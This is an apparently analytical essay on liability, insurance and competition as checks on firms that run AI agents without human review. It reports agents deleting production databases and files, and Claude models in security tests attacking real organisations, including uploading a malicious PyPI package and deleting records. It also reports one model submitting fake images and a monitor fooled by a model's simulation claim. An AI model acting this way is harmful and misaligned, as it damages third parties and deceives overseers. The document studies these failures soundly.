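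Insurance encourages safety only if premiums depend on how careful a firm is. In the example of the $10 billion accident, an insurer that could see the safeguards would charge about $1.4 million a year to a firm that spent $6.1 million on safety. The total cost would be $7.5 million, which a good business might afford. An insurer that couldn't see the safeguards would have to charge every firm the same, so an insured firm would gain nothing from spending on safety. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance then makes firms less careful than they would be with no insurance and their own assets at risk. He thought insurers could check for a safety device fairly easily but would find it much harder to judge how well a power company trains its staff.

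Insurers also have to know the catastrophe rate, and rare events provide very little data. If insurers believe the rate is 0.5% when it is 2%, the risky firm's premium drops to 2.5% of its capital. It then grows 9.5% in ordinary years and overtakes the careful firm after all.

Competition between insurers makes such mistakes more likely, because an insurer that underestimates the danger can undercut one that judges it correctly, as 20th Century undercut its rivals. Compulsory insurance can therefore move the original problem from the firms to their insurers without solving it.

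After large losses, insurers may refuse to sell cover. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, the American market for pollution liability insurance collapsed in the 1980s, and the government abandoned work on a rule that would have made hazardous waste producers prove they could pay for cleanup.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

A *bond* is a promise by a third party, usually an insurer, to pay a fixed sum if a firm doesn't meet an obligation such as sealing an old oil well. The firm pays a yearly fee for the bond. Unsealed wells can pollute groundwater and leak methane, and sealing one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Around 2000, three-fifths of Texas oil and gas producers had annual revenue below about $251,000, so many could avoid the cost of sealing their wells by going bankrupt.

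A 2001 Texas law required every producer to post a bond, or an equivalent such as a cash deposit, at its first annual licence renewal after February 2002. The state had already assigned each firm its renewal month, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of firms that already had to comply with that of firms that didn't yet. He also checked the main results against Louisiana, where the law didn't apply.

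In the year the rule took effect, the share of producers leaving the industry rose by five or six percentage points, from about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

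In the *Online Appendix* to his study, Boomhower reports that departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells relative to the size of their operations, and that violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled during drilling, fell by 69% per active rig, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. The blowout figures are the least certain because he couldn't reliably link blowouts to individual firms and used statewide totals instead.

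The bond worked partly because the companies that issued it had their own money at stake. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that these companies set their fees by a driller's finances and safety record, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. This selection happened within a year and did not require an accident.

But the bonds were too small to pay for sealing the wells. A Texas company with 100 or more wells needed a bond of only $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, when the state was paying $20,000 to $40,000 to seal one (Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*). *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of sealing an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states it examined. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas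 Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*, 2026).

Firms can also sell their old wells to companies that are likely to fail. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to go to smaller firms. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar wells that had not been sold. Some sales make sense because a small company with low costs can keep an old well producing for longer.

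Utah recently began requiring larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). This should make it more expensive for a financially weak company to accumulate old wells.

### Capital requirements

Governments can instead require a firm to hold enough capital of its own to pay for the harm, as they do with banks and insurers. The yearly cost is the extra return the owners could have earned by investing that money elsewhere. If they could earn 10% and the required reserve earns 4%, every $1 billion they set aside costs $60 million a year. The firm that might do $10 billion of harm would need reserves costing $600 million a year, six times the expected yearly harm.

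Shavell objects that such rules exclude firms that ought to be in business. His example is a chemical plant whose accidents could do several million dollars of damage but do only about $100,000 on average. If the law requires $2 million in assets, it shuts out an owner who has less but would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that both kinds of requirement can keep out people with few assets who should be allowed to take part.

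A lower requirement that varies with risk avoids some of this cost, but the regulator then has to measure the risk, and banks have a strong reason to look for risks that the rules underrate. Before 2008, European banks bought guarantees from American International Group (AIG) partly because the rules let them hold less capital against guaranteed loans. The banks met their requirements, but AIG had far too little money to pay in a crisis.

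### Direct safety rules

The simplest way to protect a careful firm from cheaper rivals is to require the same safeguards of every firm. They all then bear the cost each year, and nobody has to estimate a fair insurance premium. The requirement also works on firms that couldn't pay for an accident, as long as inspectors can close them for breaking the rules.

The regulator, though, often depends on the industry to know which safeguards to demand. DuPont helped shape the toxic chemicals law that Congress passed in 1976, which exempted chemicals already in use, including PFOA, from the checks it imposed on new ones. Companies were supposed to report dangers themselves, but when the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Safety rules also leave some risk, and because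 firms that follow them pay nothing in advance for the harm they may still cause, too many may take up a dangerous activity.

### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can pay for enormous accidents if they happen independently. Suppose it covers 100 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 billion of harm. Fair premiums bring in $10 billion a year, enough to pay for one accident a year on average. But if all the firms would have their accidents at the same time, the insurer would owe $1 trillion about once a century. If that happened after ten years, it would have collected only $100 billion, and no private company has enough capital to make up the difference.

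A single nuclear accident can be too large for private insurers. In 1957 they offered American reactor owners $60 million of cover, but a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Electricity companies would not build reactors on those terms. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's total liability to $560 million per accident.

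The limit on liability for a nuclear accident is now about $16 billion. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. Owners pay for the insurance every year but make the shared payment only after such an accident. The possibility of that payment still gives every owner a reason to worry about the most careless one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

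Even without a legal limit on its liability, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Japan had no such limit in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster produced claims far larger than the capital of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The government financed the compensation and took control of the company the following year. When the possible harm is this large, prevention depends mainly on the regulator, but until the disaster, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

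## How often, and how badly, does AI fail when it works without human checks?

A firm that lets AI act without human checks needs to know how often the AI will cause a catastrophe, how much damage it will do, and how much the firm saves by doing without reviewers. An insurer would need the first two figures to cover the firm. Researchers have good figures on how often AI agents fail at ordinary tasks, but for catastrophes they have only scattered incidents. Most studies of the benefit measure what people gain by using AI rather than what they gain by no longer checking it.

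### What does a firm save by dropping the reviewer?

In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large gain, but a person worked alongside the AI in both groups, so the experiment doesn't measure how AI performs without human checks.

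Suppose an agent does a task that used to take an employee three hours, and a colleague spends 15 minutes checking the result. Using the agent saves two and three-quarter hours. Dropping the check would save another 15 minutes, or 8% of the original time. A firm could therefore keep most of the benefit of AI and still pay for review.

But review takes up more of people's time as agents do more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured this inside the company. In October its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), up from 3.1 in mid-August (Jungco, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 2026). If a researcher spent one minute checking every ten minutes of activity at the October rate, checking would take more than four and a half hours a day. The pressure to skip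 checks is therefore growing quickly.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That figure is an opinion about the agents' value, and it doesn't separate out the cost of supervising them. Similarly, the company survey that Plumb reported counts firms that skip review but doesn't measure what they save.

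Some reviews take little work. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Skipping that question would save very little labour, though it might save hours of waiting if the engineer was asleep.

### How often does ordinary work fail?

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from better task selection. Results vary widely around these averages. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

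The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and an agent's score is the share they judge to be at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

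According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $600 each. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result cost about $930, more than hiring a freelancer would on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would lower that cost to about $360. This would save money only if somebody could pick out the 41% of projects that a client would accept.

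AI is not yet good at detecting these failures. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the July results, reports that automated judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and that of another model, Opus 4.8, about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself. For work like this, a firm that removes its human reviewers loses its most reliable way of checking what it sells.

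The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that freelance projects are more self-contained than most jobs, so tests made of them probably overstate how well agents work.

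These failures are too frequent to be tail risks, so firms have an obvious reason to keep their reviewers. The danger grows as errors become rarer, because a reviewer who finds one mistake in a thousand tasks looks like a waste of money, even if that mistake could destroy the company.

### What have unsupervised agents destroyed?

The most serious commercial incidents so far involve deleted data. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The company was a start-up called PocketOS, and the agent also deleted its backups, according to Smith (2026), *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. In July an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test copy and deleted its data. Backups restored only part of it, according to Antipov (2026),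 *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

AI agents have reportedly deleted other files as well as databases. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's claim that an agent erased his files while he was using it. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

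Larger firms have had outages. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour outage of a service that shows cloud customers in part of China their spending. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI. Whichever was at fault, the cost was negligible for a company of Amazon's size.

These accounts describe losses in files and months of work, so any comparison with a firm's capital is partly guesswork. Losing both the database and its backups could plausibly have put PocketOS out of business, since a software start-up may own little else of value. The developers who lost data did not necessarily lose their businesses. A television producer with other shows might survive the loss of a season, but a company set up to make only that show might not. Most of the known cases look damaging but survivable, and those that came close to destroying a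 firm seem to involve small firms that kept everything where one agent could reach it. Knight Capital's trading error shows that automated systems can also bring down a large firm, but it did not involve AI of this kind.

The number of incidents alone doesn't give a failure rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker, but that total would imply a much higher failure rate among ten thousand users than among ten million. Cyera also sells data security, so it may benefit from a high count. Firms have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet, but the press is more likely to report a dramatic mistake by an AI agent than the same mistake by an employee.

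A backup that the agent can't reach also offers protection, and would have limited several of these disasters to a few hours of lost work. Like exposing only part of a business to a risky practice, it limits how much can be lost, and it can cost much less than having a person approve every action.

### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had also been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

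Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

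Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, playing down signs that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and additional safeguards are running.

In the first search, Anthropic found three of these incidents among 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, including four in which Opus 4.7 attacked its target, so the rate was about one run in 23,500. That average is misleading, because these failures are rare only to the extent that the situations that trigger them are rare, and a model may fail almost every time once such a situation arises. All four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong in the same way. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took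 severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this, because none of them combined conflicting signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A company that tries an agent on its usual work for a few months will have the same gap in its testing, because it will mostly see ordinary situations.

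### What can a clean record show?

Suppose no firm in a group has had a catastrophe, and each has the same independent chance p of one per year. The chance of a clean record over n firm-years is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 firms let AI work without human checks for one year and none has a catastrophe, the yearly rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. Ruling out the risky firm's 2% rate would take about 150 firm-years without a catastrophe.

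Many firms now use agents, so firm-years add up quickly. But the calculation assumes that every firm-year tests the same thing, and firms keep changing the model. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both came out within months of Fable 5. If the 300 firms switched to a new model three months ago, they have only 75 firm-years of experience with it. The older record is still some evidence if the models are similar, but a new model can fail in new ways, and firms tend to give a more capable model more tasks and wider access.

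The independence assumption matters even more, since the clean records of firms that would all fail together count as only one.

| What the 300 firms' clean year represents | Independent years of evidence | Highest plausible yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanged model, independent failures | 300 | 1% |
| A model adopted three months ago, independent failures | 75 | 4% |
| Three models, each failing at all its users at once | 3 | 63% |
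| One model failing at all its users at once | 1 | 95% |

The last two figures are not estimates of the danger. They only show how little such a record can exclude.

Counting tasks instead of years doesn't make the catastrophe rate much easier to establish. If a firm's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and about one task in 18 million is catastrophic, the firm's yearly catastrophe rate is 2%. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the firm would need about 54 million tasks without a catastrophe, all resembling its future work.

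### Why many firms could fail together

A few developers supply the models that most companies' agents run on, so a decision at one developer can affect thousands of firms on the same day. In 2026 Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government directive, not a fault in the models (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). It later restored access. The suspension interrupted the Remote Labor Index, whose researchers had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects. A firm that had dismissed the people who did the work before would have had no quick replacement for the models.

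A hidden flaw in an AI model could do more harm than losing access to the model, which stops work without destroying anything. Every firm using the model has the same flaw, so an attacker who learns to exploit it at one firm can try the method on the rest. An update can also introduce a new error at all of these firms at once.

Using models from different developers gives less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines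 AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. In addition, it found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

A second AI, the most obvious substitute for a human reviewer, catches fewer errors if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1% of tasks and a second model normally misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous error goes unnoticed in 0.1% of tasks. If the second model shares half of the agent's blind spots and still misses a tenth of the other errors, this rises to 0.55%. Anthropic found a real example when it tested its monitors on the security incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.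 Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

These studies mostly use school-style tests with right and wrong answers, so they can't show how often two companies' agents would make the same ruinous decision. Firms also give their agents different tasks and permissions. Each of the 2026 deletions affected one victim, although thousands of other firms were using the same models. For now, the evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence that those errors would ruin many firms at once.

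## Would competition eliminate firms that run AI without human checks?

In most industries, competition would probably not eliminate firms that run AI without human checks. It would hurt a firm whose unsupervised AI often made expensive mistakes, but it would do much less to prevent rare failures and almost nothing to prevent harm to outsiders beyond what the firm is worth. Nobody knows the true catastrophe rates, but two hypothetical firms show what the answer depends on.

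### A small firm whose AI can harm only the firm

Suppose a software company has $2 million of capital and spends $60,000 a year on reviewers who check its AI agents' work. It grows 10% a year. A rival without reviewers grows 13%, but each year there is a 1% chance that an agent destroys its data and puts it out of business. A third company also has no reviewers but spends $4,000 a year on backups that no agent can reach, so the same accident costs it only a fifth of its capital.

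| Company | Growth in ordinary years | Loss in a catastrophe | Average return | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10% | None | 10% | 10% |
| No reviewers, no protected backups | 13% | Everything | 11.9% | Certain ruin |
| No reviewers, protected backups | 12.8% | 20% | 12.5% | 12.4% |

An AI accident will eventually ruin the company with neither backups nor reviewers, but the company with backups still outgrows the one with reviewers unless such accidents happen more often than about once in 14 years. So if AI can harm only the firm that uses it, competition favours limiting the damage over checking every action.

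Unprotected companies could still be common for a long time. If they fail independently and new ones replace them, their combined capital grows faster than that of companies with reviewers. The race formula gives a 56% chance that a single unprotected rival is ruined before it becomes nine times as large as a company with reviewers. With ten such rivals, the chance that all of them are ruined before reaching that size is about 0.3%.

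Imitation also favours running AI without human checks. With a catastrophe rate of 1% a year, the practice persists if each company using it leads more than one other company per century to adopt it. Plumb's survey suggests that many companies already run AI this way or plan to.

These companies could fail together if they share a supplier. The Casualty Actuarial Society names Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing to much of the economy, as points of failure that have contributed to recent near misses for cyber insurers. A backup held by the same supplier as the original doesn't help much.

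### A developer whose AI can harm everyone else

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs AI that has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 trillion of harm. Human checks would prevent the accident. They cost $50 billion a year, including the delays they cause, and so reduce the developer's growth from 35% to 30%.

The expected harm is $100 billion a year, twice the cost of preventing it. But the developer can't pay damages beyond its own worth, so its owners' expected loss is only about $5 billion. The accident would have to be several times as likely before skipping the checks cost them money on average.

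A careful developer that starts at the same size as its rival would probably drop out before an accident ruined the rival. If it drops out once the rival is three times as large, it lasts about 29 years, and the rival has only a 14% chance of being ruined in that time.

Even if the accident came sooner, the careful developer might not benefit, because careful firms can replace reckless ones only if the market survives. Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Harm on that scale would hit the careful developer's customers too, and governments might close the whole industry.

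Smaller accidents don't give the developer much reason to take precautions either. An accident that cost it $50 billion would take 5% of its value, which a firm growing this fast would recover within months. The competitive incentive to prevent an accident is strongest when the accident would cost about as much as the whole company is worth.

### When reviewers add little

Review may also stop being worth its cost as AI becomes more reliable than the people checking it. Suppose each check costs $5, a reviewer catches 60% of serious errors, and an agent makes one serious error per 1,000 actions. Checking 10,000 actions costs $50,000 and catches six errors on average, or about $8,300 per error caught. If the agent improves to one serious error per 10,000 actions, the same checks catch only 0.6 errors, at about $83,000 each.

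Suppose that one in a hundred serious errors would destroy the small company and the rest would cost it little. Catching an average serious error is then worth about $20,000, so review pays at the first error rate but not at the second.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly block two correct actions in every 10,000, that is more than the 0.6 serious errors they catch from the improved agent. Review can still be worthwhile, because wrongly blocking an action may only delay work by an hour, while approving a disastrous one may destroy the company.

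People also pay less attention when the machine is nearly always right. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how drivers who rely too much on Tesla's Autopilot become passive monitors, so human control is only nominal. If inattentive reviewers catch only 10% of the improved agent's errors, each error caught costs $500,000.

A company that drops reviewers for these reasons may be acting sensibly. It can still have people check the few actions that nobody can undo, which costs far less than checking everything. But the company is counting only its own losses. It could decide that review isn't worth paying for even when the losses review would prevent for everyone else far exceed its cost.

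### Is poor control bad for business?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about market incentives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be worth using, so businesses have their own reasons to keep it under control. They also want regulation to strengthen those reasons.

According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025), *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the assumption that AI will act autonomously wherever the stakes are high, because people don't deploy safety-critical systems that way. The paper predicts that safety will work differently in different industries, and discusses aviation and self-driving cars.

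The robotaxi industry partly supports the argument that competition eliminates unsafe firms. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise each had a serious accident and later left the business, while Waymo kept growing. But California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits before its customers had much time to react, and *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes General Motors' withdrawal to technical and financial difficulties as well as safety. Crashes also happen in public, to identifiable cars, and often enough for people to compare companies, which they could not do with a hidden flaw that causes one disaster in fifty years.

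Waymo is also an odd example of human control, because its cars make their own driving decisions and staff help remotely when a car sends a request. By 2023 that happened about 0.3 times per thousand miles, according to *Human-controllable AI*. Waymo succeeded after removing the safety driver who could intervene at any moment, so its success is better evidence for careful testing than for continuous human checks.

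Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if failures are frequent, visible and expensive for the firm that causes them. Most failures of AI agents today fit that description, including the freelance projects that clients would reject. The argument doesn't cover tail risk, and it weakens as AI improves because the remaining errors are rarer.

### Does competition reward handing over control?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competing companies and armies will adopt the AI systems that get results with the least supervision, even if those systems are deceptive or seek power. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many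 versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best.

The argument assumes that whatever helps an AI system spread in the short run also helps in the long run. If unsupervised systems regularly ruined the firms that used them, selection would work against those systems. The argument also assumes that people can't easily change what gets selected. Hendrycks doesn't think changing it is hopeless, and proposes restricting AI and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

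*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces that work. A company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake becomes slower and more expensive than its competitors, so each has a reason to hand a little more control to AI. The argument doesn't depend on AI being deceptive or causing a sudden disaster.

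Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, and on competitors being unable to agree on limits. It is strongest if AI is reliable, because each improvement that makes unsupervised AI safer for the firm using it removes a commercial reason to keep people involved. Preventing accidents could therefore speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

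These positions mostly concern different failure rates, so they conflict less than they seem to. While AI fails often, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that firms will keep it under control for their own sake. Once failures are rare, competition is more likely to reward handing over control, as Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues predict. For the small company with backups, handing over control starts to be rewarded when large accidents happen less than about once in 14 years. A careful firm would have trouble telling whether its own rate was above or below that, since even at one accident in 14 years there is nearly a 50% chance of ten years without one.

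### Are insurers charging for the risk?

So far, insurers have begun to charge for AI's ordinary failures while backing away from some of the larger ones.

Much of the withdrawal concerns general liability policies, which pay when a business harms other people. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and offences such as libel. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*) that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

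Insurers' retreat from covering AI could slow both innovation in AI and its adoption, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). He proposes four government measures to build a stronger market for AI insurance. But an insurer that requests permission to exclude AI might not use it. American International Group said it had no plans to use the exclusions it had requested, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

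The small company in the example would need cover for its own lost data, which is closer to cyber insurance. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. They have to decide whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. A policy written for break-ins might not pay if a company's own agent deletes its database.

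A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Reuters names Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re, whose policies cover problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. Insurers can estimate a price for this cover because these problems happen often.

AI developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. Semafor compares this with the early years of cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers had little historical data and suffered large losses. They later raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and improved their models, and the market survived. But they learned from many separate attacks, and insurers may not have a similar series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

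Fairly priced insurance would have opposite effects on the two hypothetical firms. A fair premium for the small company's 1% risk would be $20,000 a year, a third of what it saves by having no reviewers. If insured, it could grow about 12% every year and never be ruined, so insurance would help the practice spread. For the developer, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year, so paying $50 billion for human checks would be cheaper, provided the insurer could verify them.

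Insurers could also pay for safety improvements that no single customer would. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer covering thousands of companies that use the same AI model would have a similar reason to look for flaws in the model. If it missed a flaw, it would owe all those companies money at once.

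### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has described itself as a developer that insurers might be unable to cover fully. It warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October. Companies must file an S-1, which lists the main risks to investors, before they first sell shares to the American public.

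Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't an estimate of how likely an incident is. Still, the amounts involved make the warning believable. Reuters put the world's cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion last year. At that rate, premiums would take more than 1,300 years to cover the $20 trillion accident.

Anthropic's own money wouldn't cover much of the harm either. It had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is less than 1% of the harm in the example. It also had about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, so in a bankruptcy, victims might have to compete with suppliers for its assets. Anthropic has already had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover, and it has promised some customers unlimited compensation for losses,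 according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

An S-1 describes what investors could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. If a firm can do far more harm than it is worth, most of the possible losses would fall on the public and so belong in the second prospectus.

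The filing also describes AI working with less human supervision inside Anthropic. The company says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a flaw in one model could therefore pass into later ones and be hard to detect. Switching to a newer version might not remove the flaw.

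### What liability law could add

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by defective ones sue the developer under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes professionals make with their AI, if the developers publish enough information about how it works.

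More liability would give the hypothetical developer a stronger reason to prevent a $50 billion accident, which it could pay for, but no stronger reason to prevent the $20 trillion one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would apply before any harm occurs. It would be based on risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast developers may use AI to build more capable AI. Because every developer would have to follow the same rules, a careful one would fall less far behind its competitors by taking these precautions.

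### Can a careful developer afford to wait?

Developers held back several models in 2026, which gives some evidence of what caution costs. In April, Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic was then worth about $380 billion and preparing to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) thought the decision could pay off in the long run. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, and OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

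Keeping a model private protects the public from misuse, and it doesn't necessarily put the developer behind, because the developer can still use the model for its own research. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic's rivals slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, it would probably be the first to build AI as capable as people.

Anthropic made a more direct sacrifice when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei announced the delay in November and called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

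Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will have a much smaller effect on progress. They estimate from their model that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They expected a larger effect from Amodei's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new model to improve AI. If Anthropic kept this up, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

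So the delay is evidence that a leading developer can survive modest caution, but it isn't good evidence that a developer could survive much more if it acted alone. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. If a six-week delay pushed back all of that growth, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than it would have been without the delay. A company could survive that once, but if it lost twelve weeks of growth every year while a rival of the same size kept growing at that pace, the rival would be three times as large in a little over three years.

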